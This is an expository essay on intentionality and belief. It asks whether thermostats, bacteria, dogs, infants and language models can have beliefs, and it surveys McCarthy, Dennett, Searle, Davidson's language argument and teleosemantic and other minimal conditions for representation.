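# Degrees of Intentionality: Whether Thermostats, Cells, Insects, Animals and AI Systems Have Beliefs

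## What intentionality is and why the thermostat is the test case

Intentionality is the property of being about or directed at something. A thought about a piano has it, and so does a hope for dry weather, but the piano itself is not about anything. Almost everyone accepts that adult humans have states with intentionality, such as beliefs and desires. Philosophers and scientists disagree about what else has them. The candidates include chimpanzees, infants, bees, bacteria, language models (the neural networks behind chatbots, trained to predict text) and, at the bottom of most lists, thermostats. Researchers also disagree about whether literal belief fades out gradually down this list or stops at a definite point.

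The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the modern debate to the philosopher Franz Brentano, who claimed in 1874 that all mental states have intentionality and that nothing else does. Words and signposts look like counterexamples, since they are about things but have no minds. The usual answer, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* sets out, is that a signpost derives its intentionality from the minds of the people who made it. The numerals on a thermostat's dial are undisputedly about temperatures in the same derived way. The dispute is over whether any state of the mechanism behind the dial is about the room.

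### Content, error and attitudes

An intentional state has content, meaning that it represents the world as being a certain way, and it is correct if the world is that way. The belief that it is raining is correct if it is raining, and otherwise it misrepresents the weather. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people believe that tomatoes are vegetables and not fruit. They are botanically wrong, but their belief is still about tomatoes. The possibility of error matters because many things vary with their surroundings without representing them. A puddle varies with the rain, for example, but it has no content that could be incorrect.

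Beliefs and desires are propositional attitudes, which are states directed at a proposition. English usually expresses the proposition with a clause beginning with "that". Someone who believes that it is raining takes that proposition to be true. Someone who wants a mosquito to leave wants the proposition that the mosquito leaves to become true. Philosophers say the two attitudes have opposite directions of fit, because a belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it.

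Intentionality is easily confused with acting on purpose. An intention to post a letter is only one kind of intentional state. A memory of a holiday is another, and having it doesn't require doing anything on purpose. Intentionality also differs from consciousness, in the sense of felt experience. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) gives undirected anxiety as an example of a mental state without intentionality, because it feels unpleasant but is not about anything in particular. Conversely, a person in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France. Some philosophers hold that only conscious creatures can have intentional states, but that doesn't follow from the definition and needs a separate argument.

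### The control loop and McCarthy's claim

A simple thermostat has a sensor, a set point and a switch. The sensor's physical state varies with temperature; in many older devices it is a strip of two metals that bends as it warms. The set point is the temperature the occupant has chosen, and the switch turns the furnace on or off. If the set point is 20 °C with a margin of one degree either way, the switch closes and the furnace runs when the room falls below 19 °C. The room and the sensor warm, and above 21 °C the switch opens. The room then cools until the cycle starts again. Between 19 °C and 21 °C the thermostat leaves the furnace as it is, so at 20 °C the furnace may be on or off, depending on which of those two limits the room crossed last.

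In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist McCarthy (1979) wrote that machines as simple as thermostats "can be said to have beliefs". He ascribed three beliefs to a thermostat with a two-degree band. It believes that the room is too cold when the temperature is below the band, too hot when it is above, and OK when it is within. He ascribed only one goal to it, that the room should be OK. On his account, the thermostat has no beliefs about whether the heat is on or about its own beliefs, and it doesn't understand the concept "too cold". The parts of the sentence "The room is too cold" belong to the language of the person describing the thermostat.

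McCarthy backed the claim with a method. Let *B*(*s*, *p*) mean that a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. Anyone can write down such an assignment for any object, so a second predicate, β(*W*, *M*, *B*), expresses whether *B* is a good assignment for machine *M* in world *W*. McCarthy's criteria are deliberately loose. The beliefs should come from observation, communication or earlier beliefs, include the obvious consequences of one another, and be as consistent as possible. Together with the machine's goals, they should account for what it does. More economical assignments are better, so a stone gets no beliefs, because it does not change or behave and beliefs would account for nothing. The thermostat's three beliefs meet the criteria because they do not conflict, they arise from the sensor, and they lead to action that serves the goal, although there is no reasoning for the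 criteria to assess. Complexity is not itself a criterion, and McCarthy noted that it is hard to ascribe beliefs to a car even though a car is more complex than a thermostat.

He also held that an ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine that it would express about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He claimed that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate but only modestly useful, and he admitted that he pressed the example partly to provoke. His best case for usefulness came from the heating in his own house. The upstairs rooms were too hot, and he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that they were cold or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was. A controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water but a stuck valve had prevented it, and neither thermostat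 was mistaken. The mental vocabulary let him sort the possible faults into errors of belief and failures of action without any details of the wiring.

In his reply to Searle, McCarthy (1980) gave an example that looks like misrepresentation, in which a child fools a thermostat by holding a candle under it. The furnace then stays off in a cold room. If the thermostat has a belief about the room, that belief is false. But we can equally well describe the thermostat as accurate about the temperature of its own sensor, which is hot. Apart from the purpose people installed it for, nothing in so simple a loop makes its state about the room rather than the sensor.

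### Dennett's three stances

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) reached a similar conclusion by considering how people predict what a system will do. He distinguished three strategies, which he called stances. Someone taking the physical stance works out what the system is made of and applies the laws of physics. A person can instead take the design stance, which means ignoring those physical details and assuming that the system will behave as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but the prediction fails if the clock is filled with liquid helium.

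The intentional stance is a step further removed from the mechanism. We treat the system as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. All three stances work on a thermostat. A physicist can calculate how far the metal strip bends, a householder can rely on the device to work as designed, and either can say that it wants the room at 20 °C and will turn the boiler off once it believes the room is warm enough.

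Dennett drew the most criticism for claiming that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". One objection is that the strategy works on everything. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by treating it as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. Dennett answered that treating the lectern this way yields no prediction we did not already have. This answer addresses the lectern, but it seems to make belief depend on the observer's ignorance, since an engineer who understands a thermostat does not need the intentional stance either. Robert Nozick extended the objection to humans by imagining Martians who could predict our behaviour particle by particle.

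Dennett replied that such Martians would miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many movements of fingers and vocal cords, and the effect on the market is about the same. Only a description in terms of beliefs and desires captures what these movements have in common. How well the stance works is an objective fact, even though people can choose whether to adopt it. The reply is strong for stockbrokers but much weaker for a thermostat, where one simple mechanical rule covers everything the device does. For this reason, Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, would not attribute beliefs to thermostats. Dennett called the thermostat a degenerate case. It has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Still, he found no "magic moment" at which richer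 and richer versions of the device would begin to represent the world.

### Searle's reply

Searle quoted McCarthy's sentence about thermostats and rejected it. He argued that people say a thermostat perceives changes in temperature because tools are extensions of human purposes, so people naturally describe them in terms that belong to their users. He considered such descriptions metaphors that prove nothing about the tool. In later work he used the term "as-if intentionality" for cases where people describe a system as though it had intentional states when it has none. He held that a real belief must have propositional content, a direction of fit and conditions under which it is satisfied. It must also be the kind of state that can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or rational.

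Searle held that the study of mind starts from the fact that humans have beliefs and thermostats do not, and that any theory that implies otherwise is thereby refuted. He acknowledged that he was asserting this, not arguing for it, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts the starting point. He thought the distinction matters because if thermostats literally have beliefs, then "the mind is everywhere", and a science of mind can no longer explain what separates minds from livers and adding machines. McCarthy thought Searle had misread him. He ascribed beliefs to a system only when someone's knowledge about it is best expressed by ascribing beliefs that meet his criteria, and he did not think that telephones and light switches generally qualify.

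The two men agreed about how a thermostat works, and so did Dennett. The thermostat is a good test case because every relevant fact about it is known, so any remaining disagreement about whether it has beliefs must be about what belief is. A disagreement about a bee or a language model may instead depend on some unknown fact about the mechanism.

### Prediction, truth and degree

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether we can predict a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs to it, whether those attributions are literally true, and whether their truth is a matter of degree.

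Describing something in terms of beliefs and desires can help predict its behaviour even if the description is false. An electrician explained to Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground and sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. This was sound guidance for protecting a water pump, but few people would conclude that lightning has desires. Searle wrote that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be rational to ascribe intentionality to it, and equally rational to withdraw the ascription on learning that a formal program produced the behaviour. The predictions would be as good after the discovery as before. Such descriptions can also be true when nobody needs them for prediction, as with the people whom Nozick's Martians observe.

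Whether intentionality comes in degrees is a separate question. Searle granted that understanding has degrees, since he understood English well, French less well and German less still, but he insisted that a computer's understanding is zero. Someone can therefore accept that understanding has degrees and still deny that thermostats have any intentionality. In a draft, McCarthy (1983) rejects a "yes-or-no attitude towards mind" and considers each mental quality separately, so that a machine may have a few and lack the rest. It does not follow that any single belief is only partly a belief.

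On the threshold view, a system has no intentional states until it meets some condition, and anything that falls short has only as-if intentionality. Searle requires the system to have physical causal powers equal to those of a brain. Others require language or some particular capacity for perception or learning. Proponents of this view must explain why the line falls where it does.

On the graded view, systems can have intentional states to a greater or lesser degree. Dennett holds that the difference between a thermostat and a person is one of degree, but so large that the thermostat gives little basis for understanding how a person is organised. A defender of this view has to say what varies in degree. Bennett shows that a thermostat could have no intentional states even if intentionality comes in degrees, since some things can lack a graded property entirely.

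The third view is that all such talk is a convenient way of organising expectations and is never literally true of anything. It differs from Searle's treatment of machines because it also covers human beings, which is its main weakness. Critics have often read Dennett in this way, and he rejected the reading. Bennett suggests that one source of the trouble is confusion between whether it is true that someone believes it is raining and whether there are items in the head called beliefs. A person can say yes to the first question and remain undecided about the second.

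Several kinds of evidence bear on these views. Philosophers argue from cases and from the concept of belief. Formal models provide computable criteria, for example by comparing the length of a description of a thermostat as an agent with the length of a description of it as a mechanism. Biologists and psychologists run controlled experiments on cells, insects, infants and other animals, and computer scientists run similar tests on language models. Some researchers measure internal states directly, and others study how scientists and the public use the word "believes".

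## The argument that belief requires language

Language is one of the most demanding conditions that defenders of a threshold for belief have proposed. It excludes human infants and, if only humans have language, every other animal. The American philosopher Donald Davidson made the best-known case for this condition. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he argued that only a creature with language can have beliefs, desires or any other propositional attitude. He was asking what makes anything a thinker, so his answer applies to machines as well as animals.

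### Malcolm's dog

Davidson started from a story told by the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a neighbour's cat towards an oak tree, but at the last moment the cat swerves and disappears up a nearby maple. The dog misses this, rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. People watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Malcolm thought they would almost surely be right, so on his account the dog has a false belief.

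Davidson asked which belief the dog has. Suppose the oak is both the oldest tree nearby and the tree the cat climbed the last time the dog chased it. Does the dog believe that the cat climbed the oldest tree nearby, or that it climbed the same tree as last time? A person could believe that the cat climbed the oak but deny that it climbed the oldest tree nearby, because she doesn't know that the oak is the oldest. Philosophers call belief reports opaque because replacing one description of a thing with another description of the same thing can make a true report false. Nothing the dog does seems to favour one description of the tree over another.

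We might try to avoid the problem by saying only that the oak is the tree the dog thinks the cat climbed, without specifying how the dog thinks of it. Davidson replied that the dog must still pick out the tree somehow. If it thinks of the oak as a tree, he argued, it needs many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. There is no fixed list of required beliefs, but a creature with no beliefs of this kind has no beliefs about trees. Each of these beliefs depends on others in the same way, and we soon reach some that we have no idea how to test for in a dog. The view that a belief has its content only through its place in a network of other beliefs is called holism.

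Davidson's threshold follows from his holism. If beliefs come only in networks, a creature cannot begin with one belief and add a second. He allowed for borderline cases but thought the difference between having some propositional attitudes and having none was "dramatic". Holism alone doesn't exclude the dog, however. A dog behaves as though cats run, climb and scratch, and it might have a network of beliefs that is smaller than ours and differently organised. Davidson admitted that the considerations about holism suggest only that "there probably can't be much thought without language".

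### Stich's bone

Davidson's question about the oak also suggests a separate argument that doesn't depend on how many beliefs a dog has. Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, considered a dog's beliefs about bones. We naturally explain why a dog digs by saying that it wants a bone and believes there is one in the ground. But the dog knows nothing about what bones do in a body. It might not recognise an unusual bone, such as a whale's, and it would accept a soy protein imitation if the taste and texture were right. The word "bone" therefore seems to misstate what the dog thinks, and "meat" and "food" raise the same doubts. If no sentence of ours captures what the dog believes, it is unclear what we have attributed to it.

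Stich called the question of whether dogs have beliefs moot. He said that more information about animal psychology would not change this, because the dispute is over whether the concept of belief can properly be applied to them. In people, a state that helps to explain behavior normally has a content that we can put into words. In dogs we seem to find such states without a content that we can put into words, and our ordinary concept of belief was never designed for that case. Stich ended by paraphrasing his young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." This remark fits the graded view, and it fits equally well with the possibility that dogs fully meet one criterion for belief and fail another.

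The failure to find a sentence that states an animal's belief may also be due to the limits of English. *Thoughts Animals Can Think* (2001), a doctoral dissertation, answers the argument with theories on which the content of a belief is not linguistic. On one of these, Robert Stalnaker's, the content is a division of the ways the world might be into those that would make the belief true and those that would make it false. A dog's state could divide the possibilities in a way that no short English sentence matches.

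Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), also points out a gap in the reasoning. Beliefs and sentences may both have definite content, but it doesn't follow that believers need language unless nothing except language can have such content, and nobody has shown that. She also questions whether all human beliefs have definite content. Most adults could not say exactly where bone ends and cartilage begins, yet we still say they have beliefs about bones. Even if thought must take place in something like a language, that could be an internal code of the kind Jerry Fodor proposed, which a creature could have without being able to speak.

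Hans-Johann Glock, in *Animals, Thoughts and Concepts* (2000), drew the more moderate conclusion that the points about opacity and networks limit what an animal can think but don't stop it from having simple thoughts. A dog can show by its behaviour that it expects to be fed now, but it is hard to imagine what it could do to show that it expects to be fed next Wednesday. Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, describes this as an intermediate position, on which animals have thoughts that differ in kind from those of adult humans. On this view, the answer to Davidson's question about the oldest tree is that the dog has no thought about the age of trees but can still have one about where the cat went.

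### Surprise and the concept of belief

Davidson rested most of his case on a different argument, which Roskies sets out as follows:

1. Anything that has propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. Anything that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. Anything that has the concept of belief has language.

It follows that anything with propositional attitudes has language. Few people deny that desires and fears require some beliefs, so the dispute is about whether having beliefs requires having the concept of belief, and whether having that concept requires language.

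Davidson used an example to defend the claim that a believer must have the concept of belief. He believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket, finds no coin and is surprised. A loud noise can startle a creature that has no beliefs, but surprise in his sense requires beliefs, and a change of belief isn't enough. He must notice the contrast between his earlier belief and his present one, and so he must believe that the earlier one was false. That is a belief about a belief, which requires the concept of belief. Davidson claimed that nobody could have a general stock of beliefs without being open to such surprises, though he didn't claim that people reflect on everything they believe.

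An example from Donald Weiss shows how much the argument depends on the word "surprise". Weiss imagined Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet who hatches on Earth, grows up alone and has no language. Arthur heats a piece of unfamiliar metal and finds that he cannot hammer it into shape. He paces, sits motionless for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much hotter fire and succeeds. Weiss concluded that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson agreed that if Arthur was surprised, he had reflective thoughts, but complained that Weiss's choice of words assumed what he needed to prove. Insisting that Arthur only paused and changed his method also assumes an answer.

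To connect belief with language, Davidson argued that the concept of belief is the concept of a state that can be true or false. To have this concept, a creature must understand that it can be wrong about the world. A creature can tell colours and sounds apart, learn from experience and respond to new things as it did to similar old ones without understanding this. Two people who talk to each other do understand it, because to disagree about whether the cat is in the oak, they must have the same claim in mind and know that a shared world makes it true or false.

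Davidson had only an analogy to support the claim that a creature needs language to get the idea of an objective world. A man bolted to the ground can tell the direction of a distant object but not its distance. If he can move, he can take a second sighting and work out the distance by triangulation. Davidson suggested that two creatures who respond to the same object and to each other form a similar triangle, with language as the base line between them. He did not claim to have proved that language is the only way to get the idea: "I confess I do not know how to show this." Without this step the argument does not exclude creatures that lack language, so by his own account the argument is unfinished.

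The analogy has problems too. Roskies notes that two creatures can respond jointly to an object through action or gesture, so triangulation does not obviously require speech. She adds that a creature must already treat its partner as part of the external world before the partner can help it discover that there is one. Ludwig, in *Triangulation Triangulated*, also finds that triangulation gives only minimal help in explaining how thoughts and words come to have objective content, as Davidson wanted it to do.

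### Three senses of "concept of belief"

Roskies mainly argues that Davidson's premises seem true only because "concept of belief" changes meaning between them. In a strong sense, someone has the concept if she understands that other people can have false beliefs. Psychologists traditionally test this by asking a child where a person will look for an object that someone moved while that person was away. In the traditional findings, children fail until they are about four. But two- and three-year-olds tell us that they think the ball is under the bed, and we credit them with beliefs. If they have beliefs without the strong concept, then belief doesn't require it, and Davidson's argument fails. Some researchers report that infants pass non-verbal versions of the test before they can speak much. If they are right, the strong concept doesn't require language, and the argument fails for that reason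 instead.

Davidson could answer that toddlers do not yet have beliefs in the full sense. He held that a child's first words are only a preliminary to thought, and that a mouse with suitable vocal cords could learn to say "cheese" without meaning anything by it. This reply is consistent but hard to accept, because a three-year-old who asks for the green monkey and rejects the blue one is doing far more than the mouse.

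In a weak sense, having the concept of belief only requires grasping that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Davidson's use of surprise suggests that he had this sense in mind. But five-month-old infants look longer when a screen drops to reveal one toy where there should be two, and some monkeys react similarly when events violate their expectations. Roskies concludes that surprise does not depend on language, and so neither does the weak concept.

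This is less decisive than it seems. Longer looking shows that something in the infant registers a mismatch between what it expected and what it sees. Roskies thinks that an infant who then trusts its senses over its expectation has in essence recognised that beliefs can fail to match the world. A defender of Davidson can reply that a system may correct its expectations without any idea that expectations can be wrong. But a defender who requires that idea must explain why nobody can have a belief without it. Davidson's coin example doesn't explain this, because it shows only that adults who already have the idea use it.

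Roskies describes an intermediate sense, the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others. Some primates appear to keep track of what a rival can see, which would be a simple form of this ability without language. She concedes that there is no compelling evidence that non-human animals attribute beliefs specifically, and that doing so may require language or at least some way of using symbols. Davidson's argument is most promising in this sense, but he never explained why a creature must be able to attribute beliefs to others to have its own. Roskies suggests the reverse, that a creature must be able to have beliefs before it can have beliefs about beliefs. Davidson would say that the two abilities arise together, as parts of the same network.

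### Denying animal thought or doubting it

Couto reads Davidson more mildly, as showing only that we could never confirm that an animal has thoughts. She quotes his discussion of monkeys that cry out at danger, where he says, "I am not arguing that they don't have intentions or beliefs". She also quotes his comparison between toilet training a dog and fixing a bathtub so that it will not overflow. Training changes what the dog does, but it doesn't teach the dog that its earlier behaviour was incorrect. On this reading, we cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a creature acts for a reason or has only acquired a disposition.

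Davidson thought that a useful explanation could be false. An observer who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might have no better explanation of a missile's behaviour than that it wanted to destroy an airplane and believed it could. Davidson said the observer might be justified but would be wrong, because the desire belonged to the people who built the missile. He acknowledged that animals are a harder case, because their behaviour is much more varied than a missile's and we often have no better way to explain it than by attributing beliefs and desires. Dennett would count the success of such explanations as grounds for calling an animal a believer, at least when they capture a pattern we would otherwise miss.

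Couto's reading makes Davidson's conclusion easier to accept, but it doesn't fit everything Davidson wrote. In *The Emergence of Thought* (1997), he stated that dogs "do not have beliefs, or any other propositional attitudes". Couto's reading also fits badly with Davidson's general theory, interpretationism, which Roskies describes as leaving no gap between our best judgments about what a creature believes and what it actually believes. If no evidence could ever justify attributing beliefs to dogs, an interpretationist should say that dogs have none.

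Couto raises a further difficulty for her own reading, which is that people's words and actions are also open to several interpretations. A woman pulling on both ends of a string might want to break it, or might be testing which hand is stronger. We can ask her, but we then have to interpret her answer. If rival interpretations are enough to make us doubt that dogs think, they should also make us doubt that people do. Couto once replied that language leaves fewer rival interpretations, but later gave this up because some always remain. Her earlier reply seems better than she allows, because we don't usually need to eliminate every alternative before we accept an explanation. But if fewer alternatives mean better evidence, a well-designed experiment can improve the evidence about a dog too.

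### A later defence

Davidson's conclusion could still be true even though his argument fails, and Roger Fellows has tried to reach it with a different argument. His early conference paper *Animal Belief* described a dog, Fido, that rushes up to a piece of plastic shaped like a bone. The best explanation of Fido's behavior may be that he believed there was a bone on the lawn, but Fellows denied that Fido literally believed it. Like Davidson, he needed a reason beyond the usefulness of the explanation to attribute the belief. A later paper, also titled *Animal Belief* (2000), judges Davidson's argument inadequate and gives a new one. Fellows argued that to have beliefs, a creature must be able to tell true beliefs from false ones, and a change in its beliefs from a change in the world.

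Suppose a dog digs for a bone and finds nothing. Either the bone was never there, or another animal took it. To tell these apart, the dog would have to consider what it would have found if it had dug an hour earlier. Fellows held that this kind of thought, about what would have happened in other circumstances, requires language. His argument is more specific than Davidson's because it identifies something that a creature without language supposedly cannot do. But experiments could challenge the claim that such thought requires language. And someone who thinks a dog can simply be wrong about where its bone is will not accept that it must also be able to work out how it came to be wrong.

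### Language with little else

The same arguments apply to a system that produces fluent language but has little contact with anything else. In *Turing's Test* (1990), Davidson considered a machine that answers typed questions in good English and seems to know about the world. He thought a questioner could reasonably conclude that thought produced the answers, but not that the machine did the thinking. A programmer might have connected the words to things, leaving the machine with only connections between words. Davidson held that genuine communication is enough for thought, so the question is whether the machine genuinely communicates.

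Davidson also required that the machine's words depend on objects and events that an interpreter can observe too, and that the machine have learned from such objects in the past. A computer with a camera might produce the words "That's a dog" whenever a dog is present. If it has never learned from dogs, Davidson said, there is no reason to think that it means anything by those words. He applied the requirement of past learning even to an imagined physical copy of himself, exact in every detail and created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. He held that the copy would seem to recognise his friends but would have no thoughts, because it would have no history. Anyone who finds this incredible has a reason to doubt that thought requires a history.

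Under holism, a machine must also have many beliefs and desires. A computer can display the information that a flight leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30, but Davidson denied that it knows this, because it doesn't know what a flight is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. He also denied that a chess program wants to win if it wants nothing else. He saw no reason in principle why a machine could not meet these conditions.

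A system trained on a large body of text can answer questions about flights, cities and days of the week, so the timetable example counts against it much less than against the computers Davidson knew. The requirement of contact with the world is harder to meet. Davidson allowed that people can have beliefs about things they have never encountered, if their most basic beliefs are tied to things they have encountered. Someone who has only read about squid can believe that squid have ten limbs because she has seen other animals and counted other things. A system that has received only text has had no such encounters. The text comes from people who have seen dogs and squid, but Davidson doubted that other people's experience could substitute for the machine's own.

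Such a system also reverses Stich's problem, which was that we seem to need a belief to explain the dog's behaviour but have no sentence that states it. The machine already gives us the sentence, and we need to find out whether it expresses anything the machine believes. Davidson allowed here that it makes most sense to treat thoughtfulness "as a matter of degree", as with a developing child. This weakens the sharp line he drew elsewhere, since systems can differ in how much contact they have with the world, how long their history is, and how many connected beliefs they have.

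### What argument can settle without experiments

Philosophers can show without experiments that a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, and Roskies's charge of equivocation would be a good objection whatever studies of infants found. They can also show that an explanation may be useful without being true, as Davidson did with the missile. But whether the concept of belief requires language depends partly on what minds without language can do. Davidson could not think of a way to acquire the concept without language, which is weak evidence that there isn't one.

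Experiments alone cannot settle the dispute between Malcolm and Davidson. If a dog failed every test of whether it could reflect on its own mistakes, Malcolm could still say that it thinks the cat went up the oak, and Davidson could still deny it. Malcolm held that a creature can think that something is so without language, but that having the thought that it is so requires both language and awareness of its own awareness. Davidson used "belief" for states that require something close to that self-awareness, so much of their disagreement is about which states count as beliefs. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, likewise observe that disagreement about the nature of belief has driven most of the debate.

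The choice is not arbitrary, because we need some way to describe a dog that searches the wrong tree. Davidson said we have a vocabulary for mindless nature and another for fully developed thought, but none for what lies between. He thought there might be a deep reason for this, and that an intermediate vocabulary might be impossible. He also said that his strong distinction described only "a feature of certain concepts". His threshold may therefore reflect our vocabulary more than any sudden break between creatures that speak and those that do not.

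## Proposed minimum conditions short of language

Someone who rejects Davidson's requirement of language may still want a lower limit on which states count as intentional, because many states respond to the world without being about it. Saliva flows when food is near, but few people would say saliva represents food. De Souza Filho, in *A Dual Proposal of Minimal Conditions for Intentionality*, calls the search for this limit the problem of demarcation. He assumes that human beliefs represent the world and asks which simple sensory states also do. For example, when light makes a paramecium, a single-celled organism, swim away, some state of the cell may represent the light, or the cell may only react to it.

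A state can represent something without being a belief. For example, a monkey's visual system could represent an eagle overhead even if the monkey had no propositional attitudes.

Four cases are enough to distinguish the main proposals: the thermostat, the paramecium, a monkey that sees an eagle, and a magnetotactic bacterium. This bacterium lives in the sea, where the oxygen-rich water near the surface would kill it. It contains magnetosomes, tiny magnets that line it up with the earth's magnetic field, and it swims along the field to deeper water with little oxygen.

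### Behaviour that selection favoured

The philosopher Ruth Millikan sets the lowest limit. Her theory belongs to teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain content through biological function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, proponents generally take a thing's function to be whatever natural selection, or some other natural process of selection, selected it for. De Souza Filho gives a simplified version of the resulting condition. A sensory state represents an external condition if:

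- the behaviour that the state triggers has a biological function, and
- the system that produces the behaviour uses the state as a proxy for that external condition.

The paramecium meets both requirements. In the philosophers' example, natural selection favoured ancestors that avoided light, and the cell uses its internal state as a guide to swim away from light in any direction. Functions also allow for error, because a thing can fail to do what selection favoured it for.

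In *Teleosemantics* (2017), Papineau uses the alarm calls of vervet monkeys to explain how the hearers' behaviour fixes what a signal represents. When the monkeys hear one of their calls, they look up. Looking up helps them survive when an eagle is near, so that call is true when an eagle is near.

The same reasoning applies to the bacterium. *PHL471*, a set of lecture notes on Millikan's paper "Biosemantics", explains why she thinks the bacterium's magnets represent, roughly, the direction away from oxygen rather than north, even though the magnetic field turns them and oxygen does not. Selection favoured the magnets because they take the bacterium away from oxygen. In the Southern Hemisphere, where Blakemore, Frankel and Kalmijn reported south-seeking bacteria, magnets with the opposite polarity also lead bacteria away from oxygen. A northern bacterium carried south would swim up towards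 the oxygen, and on Millikan's account its magnets would misrepresent the way to safety.

Millikan claims little for such cases. De Souza Filho quotes her as writing that "there is intentionality here in the sort of way that zero is a number". Even that may be too generous. In *Bacteria and magnets*, a letter to the magazine *The Scientist*, Rosin denied that these bacteria navigate, because they can only move along the field lines. A sailor can read a compass and steer in any direction, but the bacterium's magnets turn the whole cell. If nothing in the cell detects the magnets' direction, the claim that the cell uses them as a proxy for anything is weak.

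### More than one mechanism

Bennett's reason for refusing beliefs to thermostats was that a single mechanical rule covers everything they do. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, turns this into a general requirement, the unity condition. A system has genuine beliefs and desires only if some range of its behaviour meets two requirements:

- a single intentional account covers the range, so that on each occasion the system did what it thought would get it a certain kind of goal, and
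- no single mechanistic generalisation covers the same range.

A thermostat fails the second requirement, so Bennett concludes that the intentional account of it is false. A hunting animal, by contrast, runs, digs, climbs or keeps still in response to various sights, smells and sounds. In all these episodes the animal has evidence that what it is doing will bring it food, and no description of its muscles and sense organs picks out just these episodes.

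A mechanistic generalisation, in Bennett's sense, links one kind of sensory input to one kind of movement. The input and the movement may each vary in a few respects, such as angle, and still count as one kind. They must be single kinds from the animal's point of view. For example, a predator might seem to us to recognise frightened prey in many situations when it is really detecting the same smell every time.

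Bennett defends the condition with an argument like Dennett's about the stockbroker. He argues that talk of beliefs and desires groups episodes that chemistry would not group together, and so lets us make predictions such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow". Davidson took this to mean that an animal could lose its beliefs when a scientist discovered a single mechanism behind its behaviour. Bennett answered that the condition depends on whether such a mechanism exists, not on whether anyone knows about it.

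The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that the condition wrongly denies beliefs to a creature with only one way of catching flies. Bennett replied that the example could describe two different creatures. If one kind of stimulus always triggers the same movement, there is little intuitive reason to credit the creature with thoughts. But if the creature makes that movement in response to many kinds of evidence, it satisfies the condition.

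Bennett also holds that we are not entitled to attribute beliefs unless we can sometimes attribute false ones. In his example, an animal snaps up flies but occasionally takes in a piece of windblown bark. We could say that it wrongly thinks the bark is a fly, or that it correctly thinks it is getting something small and dark. Bennett would decide by looking at the rest of its behaviour. If it catches flies in other ways too but ignores every other chance to eat bark, it wants flies and was mistaken about the bark. Unlike Millikan's condition, this test for error requires no facts about evolution. If a creature did nothing else with flies or bark, we would have no grounds for attributing error, and Bennett thinks that we perhaps should not describe it in terms of beliefs.

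### Perceptual constancy

A grey coffee cup half in shadow looks the same grey all over, although its two halves send very different light to the eye. Psychologists call this perceptual constancy. The philosopher Tyler Burge, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), made it a requirement for representation. In de Souza Filho's formulation, a sensory state represents an external feature only if a constancy mechanism helps to produce it. Such a mechanism lets the system keep producing the same state while the feature is present, even as the stimulation reaching its senses varies.

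De Souza Filho argues that neither the bacterium nor the paramecium has such a mechanism. The bacterium's state depends on magnetic stimulation alone, and the paramecium's on light alone. Each state occurs when, and only when, its stimulus is present.

De Souza Filho accepts Burge's requirement but adds another, which he calls the success pattern condition. The system's behaviour must be aimed at some result, and the system must use the state as a proxy for the external feature that achieving the result depends on. This resembles Millikan's condition, except that de Souza Filho leaves open what makes a result the one aimed at. An eagle's wing helps the eagle soar but fails the condition because the wing is not a proxy for anything.

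Many bodily processes that nobody would call representations have a success pattern. When blood becomes too concentrated, the hypothalamus, a region of the brain, produces antidiuretic hormone, and the kidneys respond by lowering the concentration. The kidneys use the hormone as a proxy for the blood's concentration. De Souza Filho denies that the hormone represents this concentration, because only high concentration triggers the hormone's production and no constancy mechanism is involved.

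The two conditions together are more demanding than constancy alone, although none of the four cases shows this. A camera might correct for lighting and record the cup as uniformly grey, but do nothing with the result. It would have something like colour constancy but no behaviour that could succeed or fail. De Souza Filho would exclude it because he thinks we call a state a representation partly to explain success.

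### Concepts

The philosopher Fred Adams proposed a much stricter condition for cognition in general. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, in *Are plants cognitive?*, set out and criticise his argument from *Cognition Wars* (2018). Adams held that cognition requires states that can be true or false, that these states are propositional attitudes such as beliefs and desires, and that having them requires concepts. Some plants fold their leaves when the temperature drops and open them when it rises. Adams compared them to a garage door that stops closing when a sensor detects an object in the way. He argued that information about the surroundings drives both responses, but neither the plant nor the door thinks. He concluded that biologists who say plants or bacteria learn and decide are using these words metaphorically or in a different sense.

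Segundo-Ortin and Calvo agree that hard-wired reactions to present stimuli are not cognitive, but deny that plants have only such reactions. Roots respond to gravity, water, minerals, salt and neighbouring roots, and the response to one often depends on the others. They concede that a plant might still deal with its cues one by one, with high salt overriding gravity, and that the analogy with animals would then be unjustified.

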